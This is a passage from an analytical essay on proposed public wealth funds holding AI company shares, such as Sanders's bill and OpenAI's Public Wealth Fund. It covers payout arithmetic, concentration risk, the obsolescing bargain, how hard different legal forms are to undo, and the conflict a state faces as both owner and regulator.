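Oil in the ground is a risky, concentrated form of wealth. Norway sells its oil and buys shares in about 7,100 companies, along with bonds and some property. An AI fund that received shares in AI labs and kept them would not diversify in this way. The table compares the rules of three existing funds with those of two AI proposals.

| Fund | What goes in | What it holds | What comes out |
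| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | The state's petroleum income | Shares worldwide, bonds, some property | About 3% a year, to the national budget |
| Alaska | At least a quarter of mineral royalties | A diversified portfolio | About 5% of a five-year average, split between the budget and dividends |
| Texas schools | Income from state land and minerals | A diversified portfolio and land | At most 6% of a four-year average, to schools |
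| Sanders's bill | Half the shares of large AI companies | Those shares | 5% of a one-year average, for uses Congress chooses |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not settled | AI companies and firms that adopt AI | Returns, possibly paid directly to citizens |

Concentration matters more for a fund that has to last than for one that sells all its holdings on a set date. Suppose a concentrated fund gains 70% in a good year and loses 50% in a bad one, while a diversified fund gains 25% or loses 5%. If good and bad years are equally likely, both funds gain 10% a year on average. But after five good years and five bad ones, $100 in the concentrated fund has become $44, and $100 in the diversified fund has become $236. If each fund also pays out 5% every year, $27 and $141 remain. The concentrated fund's average depends on rare, long runs of good years, much as the imaginary firm's value depends on extreme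 success.

AI shares fell in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Norway's fund also fell, by 8% in a little over four months, mainly because of American companies, as Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported in early November.

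Norway's fund fell in value by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter, and a stronger krone accounted for 472 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Fund Reports 278 Billion-Kroner Q3 Accounting Loss* (2026). The fund's shares gained 0.5% in the quarter, as energy companies rose while utilities and property fell.

If the $7 trillion fund in Sanders's bill had fallen as far as the chip index, it would have lost $1.75 trillion. The comparison is rough because the fund would also hold labs and cloud providers. One bad autumn also doesn't prove that concentration is a mistake. Norway's fund had just returned 11.5% in its best quarter since 2020, largely because of technology shares.

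Norway's fund is also less diversified than one might expect from the number of companies it owns. Skjeseth reported that ten holdings make up 20% of the fund and American investments 55%, and that Nvidia is the largest holding. The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said that chips "drive fund's value on a scale not seen before". The fund has to follow an index closely, so it buys more of whatever has become expensive.

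NBIM has tested what would happen if the AI investment boom failed to raise productivity. In that scenario the fund's shares lose 53%, its bonds gain 10% and the whole fund loses 35%, according to Benzinga's *Norway's $2.2T Sovereign Fund Models 'AI Correction' Crashing Nvidia, Broadcom*. An expert quoted by DW put the loss at about 18%, but 35% is more consistent with the fund's holdings, 72% of which are shares. A 35% loss would eventually cut the money available for Norway's budget by about 230 billion kroner a year. Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* reported Tangen's warning that markets could take a decade to recover from a depression.

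A fund that sold its AI shares to diversify would be safer, but it would give up much of its hedge against lost wages.

### Where the cash for Sanders's dividend would come from

Under Sanders's bill, the fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year, minus its running costs. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans before those costs. The 5% doesn't depend on what the AI companies pay, although Fortune (2026) described the money as coming from an expected 5% dividend paid by them.

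The companies would pay little in dividends. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, notes that technology firms reinvest most of their profits and that 5% is about ten times their usual dividend yield. At a yield of 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per American. The labs lose money and pay no dividends. For the fund to receive the full $350 billion that a 5% yield would provide, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because private owners would hold the other half of the shares. That is close to the $755 billion that the five biggest AI spenders were forecast to invest in 2026.

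Established companies also return cash by buying back their own shares. If the fund sold a proportionate number of its shares in each buyback, it would raise cash and keep the same percentage of the company. This might work for Nvidia or Apple, though the bill may not cover all of Apple's business. It would not work for a lab that needs every dollar for computing.

The fund could fill the gap by selling shares to other investors. After collecting $35 billion in dividends, it would have to sell $315 billion of stock a year, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its public offering. It would sell about 4.5% of its shares annually, and its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 32% after ten years. The public would not necessarily be poorer, since the fund would still be worth $7 trillion if the shares rose by 4.5% a year. But Cameron is right that the fund would give up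 a vote with each share it sold to pay the public a dividend.

The bill's text is unclear on whether the fund may sell shares to pay for distributions. It provides that no distribution "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the fund's shares. On a strict reading, the payout can't exceed the fund's cash, so the first checks might be about $100. On a looser reading, Congress can't force the fund's managers to sell, but they may choose to. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose idea the bill follows, expected the fund to sell shares regularly and to borrow against them.

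By borrowing, the government could keep its votes and still send out checks, at least for a while. If it borrowed $315 billion a year at 4% interest, it would owe about $3.8 trillion after ten years. If the fund were then worth half of today's $7 trillion, the debt would exceed its value. Sanders has promised that "We're not going to lose any money", even if the bubble bursts, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). That would not be true of a fund that had borrowed to pay dividends, as Nauru's government found.

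Two details of the payout formula would make the checks less dependable. For companies without a stock market price, the Treasury could use the latest transaction price. If that price was 30% too high, a 5% payout would be 6.5% of what the shares were worth. The formula also averages the fund's value over only one year, so if the fund fell by half and stayed there, the check would drop from $1,030 to $515 in the first full year.

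With a five-year average, as in Alaska, the check would fall to about $930 in the first year and reach $515 only in the fifth. Over those years the fund would pay out an extra $350 billion, a tenth of what it had left. A longer average protects households from sudden cuts, but it makes a fund sell more shares after a crash, when prices are low.

The bill only authorizes the spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money every year and decide how much of it to pay out as checks. Alaska's legislators have the same power over the state's dividend.

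### OpenAI's broader fund

OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying AI", as Noema quotes the plan. Almost every large company may soon fit that description, so the fund might look much like Norway's. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory, and the plan sets no percentage for payouts.

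A fund that held a broad stock index would share in profits that competition moved from the AI labs to their customers. It would also collect more dividends than a fund holding only the labs, because older companies pay larger ones. Broad stock indexes yield only 1–2% a year, so a fund paying out 3% would still have to sell some shares, but it could spread the sales over thousands of companies.

A fund that holds the whole market gains less than one concentrated in AI companies if those companies do end up with the profit. In Chen's singularity scenario, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level and other companies' to 1.2 times. A whole-market fund's dividends would rise to 1.5 times their earlier level, and those of a fund split equally between AI companies and the rest would rise to 2.2 times. The equal split looks like a sensible compromise for a government unsure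 who will end up with the profit.

The larger problem is the fund's size, which affects the checks far more than its choice of companies does. To pay every American $1,000 a year with a 3% payout, a fund would need about $11 trillion, roughly five times the size of Norway's. If OpenAI gave a fund 5% of its shares, a 3% payout would come to about $5.50 per person a year, based on the company's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

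### Dividends, services or saving

A government with $350 billion a year to distribute could give everyone $1,030, pay for about a third of what American public schools spend, or leave the money invested.

Equal dividends help poor families most in proportion to their income. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, cites federal survey figures showing that the top fifth of American households receive about $10,200 a year in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, and the middle fifth about $1,300. A family of four in Alaska got $4,800 from the 2026 dividend. Cutting the payment by $1,000 per person to fund the government would take $4,000 from that family, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income.

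Dividends also give voters a reason to defend a fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed Alaska's dividend, hoped residents who received a check would stop politicians from spending the savings. This has partly worked. The principal has survived for half a century, but the dividend has shrunk.

Public services are a better use of the money where people can't easily buy what they need. A thousand dollars doesn't pay for a year of school or a serious operation. But money that a fund sends to schools can replace what legislators would have spent anyway, in which case the gain goes to taxpayers. Workers who lose their jobs could also miss out. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, points out that income from the government's existing shareholdings isn't set aside for a specific purpose, and that no current rule would direct income from AI shares to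 them.

Saving moves money from people alive today to people alive later. Suppose the $7 trillion fund grew by 5% a year after inflation and paid nothing for twenty years. It would then hold about $18.6 trillion and could pay each person $2,700 a year instead of $1,030. Someone who lived through those twenty years would have given up about $20,600 to get $1,700 more a year afterward, and would need another twelve years to come out ahead. A child would gain, while most people near retirement would lose.

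Saving also does nothing for people who lose their jobs in the meantime. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests contribution rules and dividend formulas that adapt to circumstances. A formula could, for example, pay out 2% of the fund in normal years and 6% when unemployment is high. If the formula were written into law, legislators would have less room to bargain over the payout each year than Alaska's do.

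The United States is in a poor position to save because the federal government borrows heavily every year, whereas Norway built its fund while its budget was in surplus. Keeping $7 trillion in shares while issuing new debt amounts to borrowing to invest. Taxpayers gain if the shares return more than the interest on the debt and lose money if they return less.

Congress also tried to save in 1935, when it passed a Social Security law meant to build up a large reserve from payroll taxes. Within four years, according to the Hoover Institution essay, Congress had largely given up the plan and was using current taxes to pay current retirees. Those retirees were poor and the Depression was not over, so spending the money may well have been the right choice, but it kept the reserve from growing large enough to support later generations.

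## Control, conflicts of interest and broken promises

Congress soon largely abandoned the Social Security reserve, but a stake in an AI firm might have to last for decades before it paid much. The firm would have years to bargain down the share of future gains it owed the public, whereas it couldn't take back a fixed sum it had already paid. A stake also makes the public a part owner of companies that its government regulates.

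### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) explains why agreements between companies and governments tend not to last, a problem he called the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers generous terms because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has spent its money, the government's attitude changes. Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000) sums up the new attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" The government can then insist on a larger share because the company can't move the mine.

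Suppose a company spends 300 to build a mine that earns 100 a year for ten years, and the government agrees in advance to take 30%. The company expects to receive 700, for a profit of 400. Once the mine exists, the government could seize it. Even if it ran the mine less well and earned only 60 a year, it would collect 600 instead of 300. It can therefore demand 60% by threatening to seize the mine, and the company will accept because receiving 400 is better than receiving nothing. But if the government could earn 80 a year, it would demand 80% and leave the company with 200, less than the mine cost. A company that foresaw this would not build the mine.

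Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, tested this reasoning on 7,450 oil and gas fields. Until the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France often used force to protect their companies abroad. After they largely stopped, their companies delayed production by about three years in countries with weak legal institutions. Companies from other rich countries did not change their behavior, and neither did American, British or French companies in countries with strong institutions. The delays cost each host country more than $1 billion a year, but host governments' share of the economic rent rose by 20 percentage points, which left them better off overall.

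Paltseva and colleagues conclude that the companies kept governments from breaking their agreements by investing slowly and promising them more money later, so that a government always had more to gain by waiting than by seizing the field. In general, the party that could break the deal should be paid last. OpenAI's profit cap reversed this order. Investors were to be paid first and the nonprofit last, and OpenAI removed the cap before the nonprofit's turn came.

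### Which way power shifts in AI

AI resembles mining in some ways. A data center can't move, and it needs permits and a lot of electricity. Governments also control some of the supplies it needs. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) cites American limits on exports of advanced chips as evidence that Washington can still restrict access to the computing power that leading models require. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

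Other features favor the firms. A company can copy a trained model to another country in hours. It also has to keep replacing its chips and training new models, so a government that seized a data center would soon own outdated equipment. A government may also come to depend on a firm, which would have a lot of bargaining power if the army, hospitals and tax office all ran on its models. Political will can also fade. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US issued in January 2025 to limit chip exports to most countries, never took full effect because the next administration declined to enforce it.

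In most countries, power will probably shift toward AI companies. Countries with no leading lab, chip factory or large data center are in the weakest position, because an AI company can sell to their citizens without building anything there. The United States can still compel the labs based there, but it may become less willing to as its economy relies on them more. If so, the public's bargaining position is strongest now, while several labs are competing for chips, electricity and goodwill, and the public should prefer owning shares from the start to a promise that comes due only after one lab has won.

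### How hard each legal form is to undo

The table ranks five legal forms, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Legal form | Who has to agree to undo it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge | The firm that made it | Anthropic's planned fund, whose extra shares depend on the company's board |
| Contract | The parties that signed it | OpenAI's profit caps |
| Charter provision | The holder of the protected shares | The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors |
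| Statute | A majority of the legislature, usually with the executive | Sweden's wage-earner funds, which a new government abolished |
| Constitutional rule | In Alaska, two-thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters | The principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund |

A pledge can still hold if breaking it has serious consequences, but Bova and colleagues concede that firms might gain from renegotiating a windfall clause once they know who is ahead.

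If the government signed a contract for 5% of a lab, the lab couldn't cancel it alone. But the contract wouldn't protect the stake from an administration friendly to the lab, which could decline to enforce it or sell the stake back cheaply.

A charter provision is a rule in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. OpenAI Group's certificate creates a special class of shares, called Class N, that only the Foundation holds. OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) includes wording that restricts any amendment or merger that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. The attorneys general made the new company adopt those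 principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate.

A charter provision also stops working if its holder agrees to give it up, as OpenAI's nonprofit did with its right to profits above the caps. The 2025 agreements therefore require OpenAI to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights.

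Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a statute to a private deal because statutes are public and apply to every firm. But a later Congress can repeal a tax, sometimes with a bare majority in the Senate. If it repealed Sanders's tax, companies would stop issuing new shares to the fund, but the fund would keep the shares it already had until Congress ordered a sale. A sale at a fair price would only turn the stake into cash, but the public would lose if well-connected buyers got the shares at a low price.

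Canada's national pension fund has stronger protection than an ordinary statute provides. Parliament created CPP Investments in 1997 to manage the pension plan's money, and according to the Hoover Institution essay, changing its governing law takes broad agreement among the federal government and the provinces. The US Congress can't bind later Congresses in this way without a constitutional amendment, which 38 states must ratify. Even a constitutional rule protects only what it covers. Alaska's has preserved the principal of the state's fund but not the size of the dividend.

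The ranking is therefore only a rough guide. A charter provision can outlast a statute if its holder refuses to give it up. A claim is safest when someone who would lose if it were canceled has a veto and no reason to sell that veto.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that profits from AI companies may regulate them less. Critics of public ownership also expect such a government to rescue failing ones. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. Sanders's bill bars the fund from spending its own money on a bailout, but Congress could use other money.

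American states faced this conflict with cigarettes. In 1998 they settled lawsuits against four tobacco companies in return for payments then estimated at $246 billion over 25 years. In spring 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and the company had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. Philip Morris said the bond would bankrupt it. The attorneys general of 37 states asked the court to reduce the bond because it threatened a $2.6 billion payment due to the states that month, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. The judge halved the bond, and the company paid on time.

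The states were defending a company they had sued for harming public health. In Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds*, the head of Ohio's tobacco prevention foundation replied that Philip Morris, if it survived, would still be bound by the settlement's limits on its products. That is a fair point, and the states were asking for a smaller bond rather than weaker health rules. But a $2.6 billion payment was enough to bring them into court on the company's side. They had this conflict without owning tobacco shares, so a royalty or tax on AI can create it too.

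Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) summarizes a broader study by the political scientists David Konisky and Manny Teodoro. They compared public and private facilities under the same federal rules, including more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Regulators were also 20% less likely to fine the public facilities when they broke the rules. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones.

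This only partly supports the critics. Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to the difficulty of raising public money for repairs and to regulators' sympathy for other officials. Neither would apply to a rich company in which the state held a minority stake. Konisky and Teodoro also warn against concluding that governments should simply privatize the facilities.

The conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. The federal government already has an interest in AI profits through the 21% corporate tax. If it also owned 5% of a company, it would be entitled to about 25 cents of each dollar of pre-tax profit (21 cents in tax and 5% of the remaining 79). If it owned half, it would get about 60 cents. A small stake would therefore add little to the existing conflict, while Sanders's 50% stake would nearly triple the government's share of profits. A safety rule that lowered the value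 of AI companies by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion and cut each American's yearly payment by about $100.

Defenders can answer that the public would also bear the harm from a dangerous model, which private shareholders largely ignore. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company 20 and cause expected harm of 15 to the public. With no stake, the public would lose 15. With half of the company, it would lose 5, and with four-fifths it would gain 1. If the harm were 25, the public would lose even if it owned the whole company. A government that counted the harm correctly would never accept more expected harm than the company earned. But revenue from a stake appears in the budget every year and the risk of a disaster doesn't, so officials may count only the revenue.

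### Votes and board seats

Supporters of public ownership reply that an owner can restrain a company from the inside. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the central question is whether the public will get a say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for taking its stakes with almost no public debate, but not for taking stakes, and note that governments own part or all of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want board seats that let the public block harmful decisions, but they expect a voluntary deal to produce non-voting shares.

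The Hoover Institution essay takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that politicians will always want to use a public fund's votes for purposes other than returns, and recommends managers who are independent of them. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, had a similar worry in the 1930s. He feared that a large government portfolio would concentrate too much power in Washington, and Congress allowed the program's reserves to hold only Treasury securities. Norway's fund has professional managers, but Norwegians still argue about which companies it should exclude.

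The table compares four arrangements that combine money and control in different ways.

| Arrangement | Financial claim | Power over the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US stake in Intel | About 10% of the shares | Must usually vote as Intel's board recommends |
| Sanders's commission | Half of the shares | Half of the votes, and board seats |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of the shares in October 2025, plus a warrant | Appoints all directors and can halt a release |
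| Anthropic's trust | None | Appoints four of seven directors |

A passive stake like the one in Intel gives a government a reason to go easy on the company but no power to restrain it from within. It does keep politicians from running the business, which matters most to critics like those at Hoover.

Sanders's bill would give the fund's votes to an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members from lists that Senate and House leaders submit, with at most four from one party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own stakes in the companies, and would have to publish their votes every quarter. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals don't include a high return, although the size of the public's checks would depend on it. The fund's representatives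 on company boards could pursue the same goals even if doing so hurt the company's finances, and nobody could sue them for it.

Because the bill claims half of every class of stock, it would also claim half of OpenAI's Class N shares. The Foundation would then need the commission's agreement to appoint OpenAI's directors. This would weaken a charity's existing control over the company, although the bill is meant to increase public control. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the general vote would fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

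The bill also forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. This prevents an owner of half of every lab from helping them all raise prices. But such an owner could also get all the labs to slow down together for safety, which no lab wants to do alone, and the provision might forbid that too.

The OpenAI Foundation's power comes from its special shares rather than its 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy note that it could sell every ordinary share and still control the board. Selling would weaken it somewhat, though, because shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. While the Foundation owns 26%, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal. If it owned 22%, about 85% would, and if it sold all its shares, two-thirds would be enough. A public offering would bring in new shareholders who could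 join such a vote, but OpenAI does not plan one in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

The Foundation's directors have real authority over safety. Their Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board.

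But most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill, who thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation has the same conflict as a state that owns what it regulates. At the end of 2025, nearly all of its $167 billion in assets consisted of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so halting a release could shrink its endowment. The warrant's deadline may add to the pressure not to halt one.

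The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, but they can appoint and remove a majority of its board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this removes the profit motive but relies heavily on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

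Legal authority may not be enough to control a company in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors behind the dismissal left. The episode shows that a company's employees and investors can overpower its legal owner when they can threaten to leave. A later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, so the episode doesn't show how a board that blocked a dangerous release would fare.

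The best reason for a government to want board seats is information. Directors learn about models before the public does, whereas a regulator may find out only after release. But a law could give inspectors the same access without the government taking a share of the profits.

### Who counts as the public

During Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring, the state's Department of Justice explained that its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity." The 2026 fund proposals are meant for a narrower group. The U.S. Senate bill says the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity," but it directs the payments to the American people. OpenAI's proposed fund is for "every citizen."

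The choice matters because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Sanders's bill could pay each American $1,030 a year, but the same money shared among the world's 8.2 billion people would come to about $43 each. That is trivial in a rich country but about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

There are practical reasons to pay Americans first. Only the United States can readily tax the shares of American labs, and Congress answers to American voters. But the labs trained their models on writing from many countries and sell to customers in most of them. A call-center worker in Manila who loses a job to an American model can't vote for Congress but needs insurance as much as one in Ohio does.

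Other governments can tax AI sales in their own countries, which amounts to a national royalty. But Canada, which has more leverage over the United States than most countries do, dropped its 3% tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Firms could pledge a share for the whole world, as in the Windfall Clause, or a charity could hold one, as the OpenAI Foundation does now. The Foundation's assets come to about $20 per person worldwide, so equal payments would achieve little. It has instead committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Medical research could help people everywhere, if they can afford the treatments.

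The third form is a treaty. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention requires countries to share revenue from oil and minerals that they extract from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Payments start at 1% of production in the sixth year, rise to 7% by the twelfth, and go to other member countries through an international authority. In the four decades after the signing, no country made a payment, mainly because no such site had produced for long enough. The United States never joined. Vernon also doubted treaties. According to Eden, he thought that investment treaties promised little and were easy to breach, and that the world was not ready for a strong global agreement on multinational companies.

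Statutes and constitutions protect the citizens of one country, so a claim on behalf of all humanity has to rest on weaker legal forms. The officials who can enforce OpenAI's promise to humanity are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who each represent a single state, and Delaware has about a million people.
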